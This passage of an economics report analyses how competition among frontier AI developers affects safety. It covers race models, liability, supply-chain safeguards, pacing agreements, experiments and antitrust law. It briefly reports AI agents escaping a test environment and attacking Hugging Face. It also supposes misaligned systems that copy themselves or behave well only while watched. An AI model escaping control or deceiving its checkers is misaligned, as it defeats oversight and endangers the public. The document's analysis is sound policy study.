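The 75% for three developers is an input. Gan takes it, along with the 18 months and the number of companies, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The AI Futures Project offers the numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to align. Gan then assumes that the three racing developers put half their computing power into research, and sets κ to match. The model can therefore only suggest how the developers' speed would change if the number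 of rivals changed and everything else stayed the same, and it is not evidence that competition makes real developers race this hard.

The assumed division of computing power is also uncertain. In the race, research and safety together take 55%, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

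The main version also assumes that extra developers do not add to the total hazard at a given research share. In an alternative version, each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, much as in one of Jensen and colleagues' cases. The threshold then peaks at 8.3% with three developers and falls to 7.5% with five, because each developer's expected share of the prize shrinks relative to everything else it could lose. The formulas give a research share of about 50% with three developers and 35% with five. Total risk still rises, from roughly 56% with two developers to 75% with three and 87% with five, because the extra sources of hazard outweigh the slower pace. Gan finds that the risk rises with every added developer in the cases calculated, which go up to five, but does not prove that it always does.

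The value of a head start, κ, matters about as much as the number of developers. If κ were half as large, three developers would put 8% of their computing power into research and the risk would be 49%, slightly lower than with two developers at the original κ. If κ were twice as large, they would go to the 95% limit. A market with three developers could therefore be safer than a winner-take-most market with two, if its customers readily switch to a later but better model.

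The 6% under the common rule depends on having almost six years. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. If the common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, its best result is a 7.7% research share and a 47% chance of catastrophe, only six percentage points lower than in a race between two developers.

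*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and finds that some domestic rules lower the leading country's own risk but raise worldwide risk. For instance, a monthly limit on risk slows the leader mostly towards the end of the takeoff period, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

### The contest and the shared hazard

Racing developers go faster than the common rule would allow, both because they are competing for the prize and because of an externality. With three developers, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

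If a government first removed the contest, so that speed no longer affected who won the prize, developers would cut their research share to 0.33% and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. That drop is 63 of the 69 percentage points separating the risk under racing from the risk under the common rule, so the contest appears to explain about 91% of the gap.

Suppose the government removed the externality first, by making each developer count all of the hazard from its own research. The threshold would fall to 2.75%, the research share to 3.1% and the risk to 33%. Removing the contest afterwards would lower the risk to 6%, which accounts for 27 of the 69 points, or about 39%.

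The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every private gain from speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large, so removing either force also removes much of the other's effect. The average over the two orders of removal is 65%, but neither that figure nor the 91% measures how much of the danger in the real industry comes from the contest.

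The split also depends on the assumed danger. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule gives 3.8%, and the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. If the assumed chance is below about 11.8%, a 50% research share can't be an equilibrium, however strong the contest, because impatience and the externality alone push developers to go faster than that. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, but these aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, and Gan expects the conditional figure to be higher.

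The length of the takeoff creates a similar problem, because the model cannot reproduce the 50% race if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, and published median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. With κ at its original value, three developers would instead put 95% of their computing power into research in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff.

### Requiring more safety research

Developers in this race do not choose their safety effort. They earn nothing from customers before the takeoff period ends, so if they could choose, they would move customers' computing power into safety. The model is therefore about how fast developers go and cannot show whether competition makes them spend less on safeguards.

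Gan tests the effect of imposing a higher safety share on all three developers. Raising it from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. If the developers had kept their research share at 50%, the formulas would give about 46%. But safer models make each month of delay less valuable, so developers raise their research share to the new maximum of 75%, which undoes part of the reduction in risk. If they also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%.

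The AI Futures Project also suggests a 25% minimum for safety research, but adds a 70% minimum for outside customers, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. This combination is closer to a common rule than the safety requirement alone is. In Gan's race, limiting every developer to a 5% research share lowers the risk to 40%, even if the safety share stays at 5%.

Better safety research methods would have a similar effect to a larger safety share. If developers learned 25% more from each month of safety research, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% after they sped up. If they learned 25% less, they would race at the 95% limit with a risk of 89%. Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, so it is unknown which case is closer to reality.

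### Restraint by one developer, and open publication

If one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06% on its own, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Most of this reduction comes directly from the first developer's cut. If the other two had not reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, because almost a third of the original hazard would have disappeared.

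Milder restraint by one developer does little better. If it goes down to 5%, the risk is 65%, compared with 40% under a common limit of 5%. A voluntary pledge by all three to follow the common rule would not hold, because each could gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word.

If one developer slows down, its rivals will not necessarily do the same. In a nearly level race, they slow down if the prize divided by the basic value is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is smaller. With three developers the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio that Gan assumes, so a very small act of restraint has no effect on rivals. With four developers and the same prize, the threshold would be 8, and rivals would speed up. This is less encouraging than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that a credible commitment by one firm can lead its rivals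 to be more careful.

Open publication works much better in the model. If every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, they all work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and extra research no longer improves anyone's odds. The externality also disappears, because one developer's research now changes everyone's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion. The threshold falls to r, and developers slow to the same pace as under the common rule without being ordered to.

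Existing open-weight models are far from this ideal. A company that releases a model months after finishing it has already had its head start, and it need not publish how it made the model or what it is working on next. Gan also notes that private research would restore some of the competition and that foreign rivals could use the published findings. The hazard in the calibrated model also does not depend on how many people can run a powerful AI system, with or without its safeguards.

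### The White House Accord and competition law

Gan applies the results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed this voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord does not limit capability research, so the threshold for a racing developer stays at 8.3% and the race does not slow. Audits could still lower the risk by getting developers to do more safety research, as with the imposed 25% share. Making the same commitments legally binding would not change the incentive to hurry. However, the model does not include auditors, so it cannot predict whether they would find dangerous behaviour or prevent a release.

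A common rule on research would affect speed directly, but might conflict with competition law if developers agreed on it among themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) that American law could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Gan favours distinguishing agreements on safety standards or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The model includes no prices or customer demand, so it cannot show that exempting pacing agreements would be harmless. Under the common rule, customers would get about 95% of developers' computing power instead of 45%, but would wait more than four years longer for the best models.

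## The case that customers, liability and competition lead developers to build safeguards

In the race models above, a developer that takes precautions loses speed and gains nothing from its customers. Defenders of the market think these models omit the main reason companies make safe products. A bank will not let an AI system move money if the system sometimes ignores instructions. A developer whose system does damage can be sued and can lose customers to a more careful rival.

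The founders of Anthropic have made this argument repeatedly. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees "synergies" between safety research and building models that appeal to companies, because businesses "value trust and reliability". Customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure than others. Amodei also believes that selling to businesses brings a developer's incentives closer to its customers' interest in safety, whereas relying on advertising gives a developer a reason to make its products addictive.

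Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues in WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* that nobody asks for a less safe product. She compares being open about AI's dangers to a carmaker publishing its crash tests, and she expects the market to regulate itself to some extent.

In TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Dario Amodei goes further, claiming that Anthropic's way of competing can start a "race to the top" on safety. If one developer offers a safeguard and customers come to expect it, its rivals have to follow, as in the two-firm example when customers reward the more careful firm. Once both firms have built the safeguard, it no longer gives either an advantage, but a firm that dropped it would lose customers.

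This argument draws on earlier economic theory. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that a firm maintains quality if cheating would lose it more in future profits than it would save. Suppose a developer can save 10 by quietly dropping a safeguard, but its customers would soon notice and leave. If it makes a profit of 1 a month from them and would have kept them for two years, it loses 24 to save 10. If price competition cuts that profit to 0.3 a month, it loses only 7.2, so dropping the safeguard is profitable.

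A good reputation is worth protecting only if customers can leave and prices are above cost. The fierce price competition that Korinek and Vipra saw in 2024 would mean that customers can leave, but it would also push prices toward cost. Dario Amodei does not claim that safety pays for itself. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder.

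### How a monopolist chooses quality

A monopolist may supply too much quality as well as too little, even though its customers have no other supplier. Michael Spence showed this in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), as did Eytan Sheshinski in *Price, Quality and Quantity Regulation in Monopoly Situations* (1976). When a monopolist improves its product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, who is on the verge of not buying. But the benefit to all customers depends on what the improvement is worth to them on average.

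Suppose a developer sells one model at one price to 50 banks, which would pay up to 30 each, and 50 shops, which would pay up to 20 each. Running the model costs nothing. The developer charges 20 and earns 2,000, because selling only to the banks at 30 would earn 1,500. It could add a safeguard that costs 5 per customer and is worth 12 to a bank and 2 to a shop. The safeguard is worth having, because its average value of 7 exceeds its cost. But the shops would pay only 22 for the safer model, so the developer would earn 3 less per customer by adding it. The developer leaves the safeguard out, because charging 42 and selling only to the banks would also earn less, at 1,850.

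If a different safeguard costs 9 and is worth 12 to a shop and 2 to a bank, its average value is still 7, which is less than it costs. But now every customer would pay 32, and the developer would earn 2,300 by adding the safeguard.

Competition could correct the first mistake, because a rival could offer the banks a safer model for less than 12 extra. A monopolist could also correct it by selling two versions. Which mistake is more likely with AI depends on who the marginal customers are. A monopolist has a strong reason to reassure them if they are hospitals that hesitate to use AI at all, but little reason to spend more on safety if they are small companies looking for the cheapest model.

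### Safeguards along the supply chain

Many customers use AI through products that other companies build on a frontier developer's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The model lowers the agencies' costs, but if it gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency pays for the mistake.

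The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies decide how much training to add, then compete for customers. The developer's training benefits all the agencies, while an agency's training makes only its own chatbot safer.

A safer chatbot has fewer costly accidents, so an agency that invests in safety can serve customers more cheaply and take business from its competitors. Business that moves from one agency to another doesn't add to the industry's profit, so competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise that profit. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents and the agencies' services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that two agencies would each aim for about 15% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. Five agencies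 would each aim for 53% more.

More competitors do not necessarily make each product safer. With the same numbers, each of five agencies aims for 17% less safety data than each of two, because it has fewer sales to justify the cost. Tsoy finds that total investment in a product's safety can rise again when there are many agencies, because the developer then has more customers for its own training.

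The developer may still invest too little. In the main version of the model, it pays nothing for accidents and gains from safety only through the higher fees agencies pay for a safer AI model. With flat subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it receives half of what its training saves the agencies. If the usefulness of its data to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would together pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee. As long as they add enough training to reach their own targets, the developer's low investment mainly makes safety more expensive.

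A minimum safety standard for the agencies' products makes no difference if they already meet it. A stricter one raises the agencies' total level of safety and never reduces the developer's investment. If the standard applies to the developer's model instead, the agencies may cut back their own training, but not by enough to make their products less safe. Fines for accidents also increase investment but lower profits, while subsidies increase it at the taxpayer's expense. Very strict rules could lead the agencies to give up the model or the developer to leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks, so these results apply to everyday errors such as bad advice and offensive answers.

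*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard can make a product less safe. In the model, a general developer builds an AI system and a specialist adapts it for one use, such as health care. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety. The table works through the safety part of the paper's simplest example, in which the companies split revenue equally and each company's cost is the square of its effort.

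| | Developer's safety effort | Specialist's safety effort | Final safety | Developer's net gain | Specialist's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist's product** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| **Minimum of 0.5 for the developer's system and 1 for the specialist's product** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

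Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety the developer provides, so a developer that did nothing would end up with a much less safe product and less revenue. A minimum of 0.4 forces the specialist to fill the gap, so the developer stops contributing and final safety falls by a fifth. Suitable minimums for both companies prevent this and even raise both companies' profits, because each can rely on the other to contribute. Laufer and colleagues show that in a wide range of such games, some weak rule on the specialist reduces safety. Letting the companies renegotiate their revenue split does not reliably prevent this.

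Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and its lack of downstream competition and fee bargaining. The effect also depends on how downstream firms respond. In Tsoy's model, these firms already make up for missing training until they reach their own targets, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to leave the work to them. Before imposing a standard only on downstream firms, a regulator would need to know whether they already compensate for a less safe model.

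### Releasing early or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when developers release a system that may be unsafe. They start with one developer making a single decision about release. Suppose a safe system brings the developer a profit of 10 and its customers a benefit of 20, while an unsafe system does harm of 100, of which the developer pays 10 in damages. The developer gains from releasing the system if the chance that it is safe is above 50%. Society gains only if that chance is above 100/130, or about 77%, because a safe system is worth 30 to society and an unsafe one does harm of 100.

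Damages of 33.3, a third of the harm, would raise the developer's threshold to 77%. A third is enough because the developer receives only a third of the benefit. If it had to pay the full 100, it would wait for a 91% chance of safety. It would then keep a system with an 85% chance off the market, even though releasing it would be worth 10.5 to society on average.

Choi and colleagues then add a second developer and a second period. Each developer can release its system in the first period, or test it and decide in the second whether to release it. Tests never fail a safe system but may pass an unsafe one. An early release reveals for certain whether the system is safe, and the developer withdraws it if it is not. If only one developer releases early and its system is safe, that developer keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives.

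The next table shows one developer's expected profit when damages are 33.3 and the chance of safety is 75%, just below society's threshold. Tests are perfect, and the systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. A safe system that enters early and alone keeps 70% of the market.

| | Rival releases early | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer releases early** | 3.3 | 4.4 |
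| **Developer tests first** | 2.3 | 3.8 |

Each developer earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if they both tested first. Early release also costs society 2.5 on average. Damages that would make a lone developer choose correctly are therefore too low when two compete. Damages would have to exceed 42 to make testing the better choice whatever the rival does. A lone developer facing damages of 42 would wait for an 81% chance of safety, which is slightly too cautious.

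Developers have less reason to race when releasing first brings a smaller advantage. If the first developer to release keeps only 60% of the market, neither gains from releasing early while the other tests, but each would release early if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the first developer keeps only 55%, both test before releasing.

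Developers are more likely to race when their systems are similar, because a head start is worth most when both systems turn out to be safe and compete later. If each system has a 75% chance of being safe, both are safe 75% of the time when they share the same flaws, but 56% of the time when their flaws are independent.

When tests are less reliable, each developer may instead wait for the other to take the risk. Suppose damages are 10, each system has a 40% chance of being safe, and tests catch 80% of unsafe systems. A safe system that enters early and alone keeps 55% of the market, and the two systems again have the same flaws. If both developers test first, they earn 0.92 each. If one releases early while its rival tests, it earns 0.20, and the rival, which learns from the result, earns 1.80. Neither wants to go first, although an early release by one of them would raise their combined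 profit from 1.84 to 2.00.

Developers would be better off with more entry than this, but their reluctance to go first can protect the public. Choi and colleagues find that society does best when nobody releases early, provided the possible harm is large enough and the future does not count for much more than the present.

Besides setting damages correctly, Choi and colleagues suggest supporting open-weight models to reduce the first developer's advantage, and giving academic researchers more computing power to make AI systems less alike. They also see a case for direct regulation, because governments may have little influence over the first developer's advantage or how alike AI systems are.

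The model covers when developers release a system, and the three economists leave investment in safeguards to future work. They compare two competing developers with the same two acting together, so their results do not show whether five developers would be more careful than three. They also assume that a developer can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but may not hold for a misaligned system that has copied itself to other computers.

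### When a developer cannot pay for the harm

Liability can deter a developer only up to the amount it has to lose. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and under limited liability its shareholders lose no more than they invested. Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article of that name.

In the single-developer example, damages of 33.3 led to the right decision. If the developer has only 20 to pay in damages, it will release the system once it is 67% likely to be safe, instead of 77%. If it is nearly bankrupt and has only 2, it will release at 17%, because it keeps the profit if the system is safe and its victims bear most of the loss if it is not.

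Even a highly valued developer may be unable to pay for a large disaster. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' lawsuit over pirated books. Kahn writes that the company, then valued at $183 billion, might have gone bankrupt if it had lost in court. A catastrophe could do far more harm than a copyright violation, and in the worst case no court would be left to award damages. Compulsory insurance would cover damages beyond a developer's own assets, but only up to what insurers could pay.

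Competition has two opposite effects on how careful liability makes a developer. If competition cuts the profit from a safe release from 10 to 5 and damages stay at 33.3, the developer needs an 87% chance of safety before releasing, because it has less to gain. But lower profits also leave it with less money to pay damages. If it has only 10, its threshold falls to 67%. A profitable monopolist has more to lose in court, so liability could make it more careful than a competitor with thin margins.

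### Safeguards that customers do not pay for

Customers will pay for safety that they can observe and that protects them. A travel agency cares whether its chatbot misleads customers, because it will hear their complaints and lose money from the mistakes. It has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops the underlying model from escaping its developer's control. Such a safeguard mostly protects strangers, and one agency's choice of supplier hardly changes the overall danger. Even a customer that worries about AI catastrophes may therefore buy the cheaper model and hope others pay for the safer one.

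Reputation is also a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. After ten years, the careless developer has a 99% chance of a clean record, compared with 99.9% for the careful one. Although the careless developer is ten times as dangerous, customers could hardly tell the two apart from experience until a catastrophe had already harmed people.

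Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has suggested thinking of safety as protection beyond the improvements that customers reward. If a bank will pay more for a model that follows instructions, then following instructions counts as performance rather than safety. By this definition, the market underprovides safety even if AI products are becoming more reliable. Evidence that companies pay for reliability therefore does not show that they would pay for protection against a catastrophe.

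How much protection remains depends on how much safety work also improves the product. Kahn points out that businesses also care about two of Anthropic's main research subjects, making models follow human intentions and finding out why they produce the answers they do. Ordinary competition could therefore produce some of this safety research as a by-product.

However, a misaligned system might also do its work well, at least while people were checking it. Customers would then be satisfied with a dangerous model, and competition for their business would give developers no reason to look for the problem. Independent tests could reveal some of these dangers, as crash tests do for cars. But crash tests help to sell cars partly because buyers expect to ride in the cars themselves. Unless regulators or insurers required a good result, a test of how well a model protects people other than its user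 would appeal only to customers willing to pay for strangers' safety.

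## The case that competing developers can slow down together

If customers will not pay for a safeguard, developers might still provide it together, each slowing down because the others do. On this view, the number of developers matters less than whether they can see and respond to what their rivals do. In Gan's model of the race, a voluntary pledge to slow down fails because each developer sets its speed only once and cannot react when another breaks the pledge. Real companies can change speed at any time, so a developer that speeds up has to consider how its rivals will respond.

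### Safety as a collective action problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. They point out that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate with a rival: trust that the rival will cooperate too, a large gain for both if they do, a small loss if the company is the only one taking care, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a large loss for both if neither takes care.

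In the two-firm example from the start of the report, trust alone cannot help, because a firm gains 1.8 by leaving the safeguard out, whatever its rival does. But suppose the firms face the same choice repeatedly, and a firm that leaves the safeguard out while its rival builds one expects to lose 2.8 later, when the rival stops building safeguards too. That firm then ends up 1 worse off than if it had built the safeguard, while a firm that builds alone is still 1.8 worse off than if it had not. A firm will therefore build the safeguard if it is more than 64% sure that its rival will. If it could also drop the safeguard quickly on finding itself alone, reducing its loss from 1.8 to 0.6, it would need to be only 38% sure.

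The number of firms still matters in this calculation. Suppose each rival is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, and a single defection ends the arrangement. A firm with one rival can be 90% confident that the arrangement will hold, but a firm with four rivals only 66%, barely above the 64% it needs.

Askell and colleagues think that one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats. They make an exception for very rapid progress, because if one new system could put its developer years ahead, its rivals might have no later chance to retaliate. They also acknowledge that a company may break an agreement by accident, or that nobody may be able to tell whether it has broken one.

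### Two firms that watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. The threshold represents the state of alignment research, or how well institutions have prepared.

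There is no risk of disaster while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the hazard immediately, because the existing model stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

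Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. A firm using the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, unless it is too far below them. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait.

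Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 40% a year, while its rival's lowers them by 20%. The threshold rises half as fast as full speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. Each firm's profits then grow by 20% a year if both race, or by 10% a year with no risk if both slow to the rate at which the threshold rises. The firms do better by racing together only if the hazard is below 10% a year.

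A second cutoff applies when a leader's rival is certain to race. If the leader slows to the pace of the threshold, it gives up half of the 40% growth that comes from its own progress, and its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. The leader will therefore slow down only if the hazard it avoids is above 20% a year.

The table shows what each outcome is worth to a firm, in multiples of its current annual profit, if both firms start level at the threshold and discount the future at 30% a year.

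| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 15% a year | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% a year | 5.0 | 2.9 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 5%, no threat can deter the firms from racing, because each can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 6.7 by racing, whatever the other does. At 25%, a leader slows down even if its rival will not, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms always to race.

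The outcome at 15% depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both prefer to pace together, but a firm that paced forever while its rival raced would get only 2.2. It would lose business to the rival and still face the full hazard, which depends on the more capable firm. Pacing can last if each firm will race permanently once the other speeds up. Neither firm then gains by speeding up first, since it would get 4.0 instead of 5.0.

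Firms also have to start slowing down early. In the example with a 15% hazard, two equally advanced firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety work can catch up within about a year. Otherwise they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and would still face the existing danger. With a 25% hazard, they would wait up to about two years. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because the firms give up less growth. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 5% and 10%, and a 15% hazard would rule out racing.

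These results assume that both firms know the hazard and where the threshold lies, which nobody in the real industry does. A firm that believed the hazard was 5% would race, even if its rival believed it was 15% and wanted to pace. The model also has only two firms and no new entrants, so it cannot show that the number of developers is unimportant. The firms count only their own lost profits, and with a hazard of 5% a year they race even though the chance of a disaster within five years is 22%.

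### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

A developer's best model is often unreleased, so Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, a one-year lag lets the firm gain a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

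The firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is higher. The formula implies that with a hazard of 11% a year, just above the lower cutoff, pacing is possible only if the lag is no longer than about six months. At 15%, the limit is about three years, and above 20%, pacing is possible with any lag. Prompt disclosure makes pacing possible in more cases but does not guarantee it, because two level firms that both expect a race will still race.

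In this version, a model brings neither profit nor risk until its developer deploys it. Events in July 2026 cast doubt on the assumption about risk. About 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Holland & Knight report that roughly 95% were running an internal research model. If undeployed models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret takes on more risk than Fudenberg and Koh assume. But it may also gain more, because it can use those models to speed up its research.

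Armstrong and colleagues found that teams often take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, which seems to contradict the case for openness. But in their model, each team learns how capable its rivals are and chooses its safety level only once, so rivals can't respond when the leader cuts its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm observes its rival's behavior over time, can speed up if its rival does, and has years of future profits to lose.

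Continuous reports on each developer's progress could therefore help developers slow down together, while a single announcement that two developers are nearly tied might prompt them to speed up. The older result would also matter more near the end of a race, if one developer was about to gain a permanent lead and no longer had to worry about retaliation.

### Races in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online as rival companies in a simple race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in that round, whatever the rival chose. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds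 on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings. Only winners and joint winners faced this risk. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and for one who chose Unsafe half the time, it was half that. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 points in the 10% group but only 7 in the 90% group.

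The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Participants in the 90% group did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those in the 60% group, and scores on a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict participants' choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this estimate was barely significant in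 one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%. People's choices also varied much more than those of most models.

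In further races among three to five language models, Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano normally chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the researchers told it that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when it was leading (63%) than when it was last (50%).

The models may not have understood the game well enough for these choices to count as strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, model choices changed when the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q.

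Games like this are weak evidence about companies. The human players were strangers making quick decisions alone, whereas a company has a board, investors, lawyers and a reputation to protect. The players could not negotiate or sign an agreement. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. At most, it supports the assumption that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. Such responses can make a threat of retaliation believable, but they can also start a race after a single lapse.

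### Calls to pace the frontier

In 2026, many people in the industry asked for a slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means developing capabilities more slowly than a company could, so that safety work can keep up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

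Dario Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Holland & Knight, he argued that companies were using AI to develop more capable AI faster than safety research could keep up, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how inadequate existing safeguards were. He proposed three steps short of a halt. The first is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could come from organisations such as METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could also help rivals learn of a developer's internal progress sooner.

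Amodei also asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours. Their support may have increased trust between the companies, but a public endorsement is easy to make and to abandon. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep limiting their pace because they can see each other's speed and will respond if it changes.

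The White House Accord, which six companies signed later that month, did not solve this problem. It does not limit capability research, so auditors have no agreed pace to check. The audits could still help developers slow down together if they revealed how far each company's internal models had advanced and rivals learned the results soon enough to respond.

### What antitrust law allows

The legal risk of a pacing agreement comes mainly from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge such agreements by one of two main standards. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits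 to competition against the harm. Even this more lenient standard may be hard for safety agreements to meet, because preventing a catastrophe is not obviously a benefit to competition.

Felstead applies antitrust law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work on a type of model when one of them finds that it has dangerous capabilities. Developers that each decide independently to pause, perhaps under public pressure, face little legal risk because they have made no agreement. A contract to pause together is much riskier, since a court could see it as a plain restriction of output. Developers that pause because the government requires it by law do not violate antitrust law.

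The hardest case is one in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed a test. One company's failed test would reduce another company's output, much as it would under a direct agreement. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies an argument for the more lenient standard, but not a certain defence.

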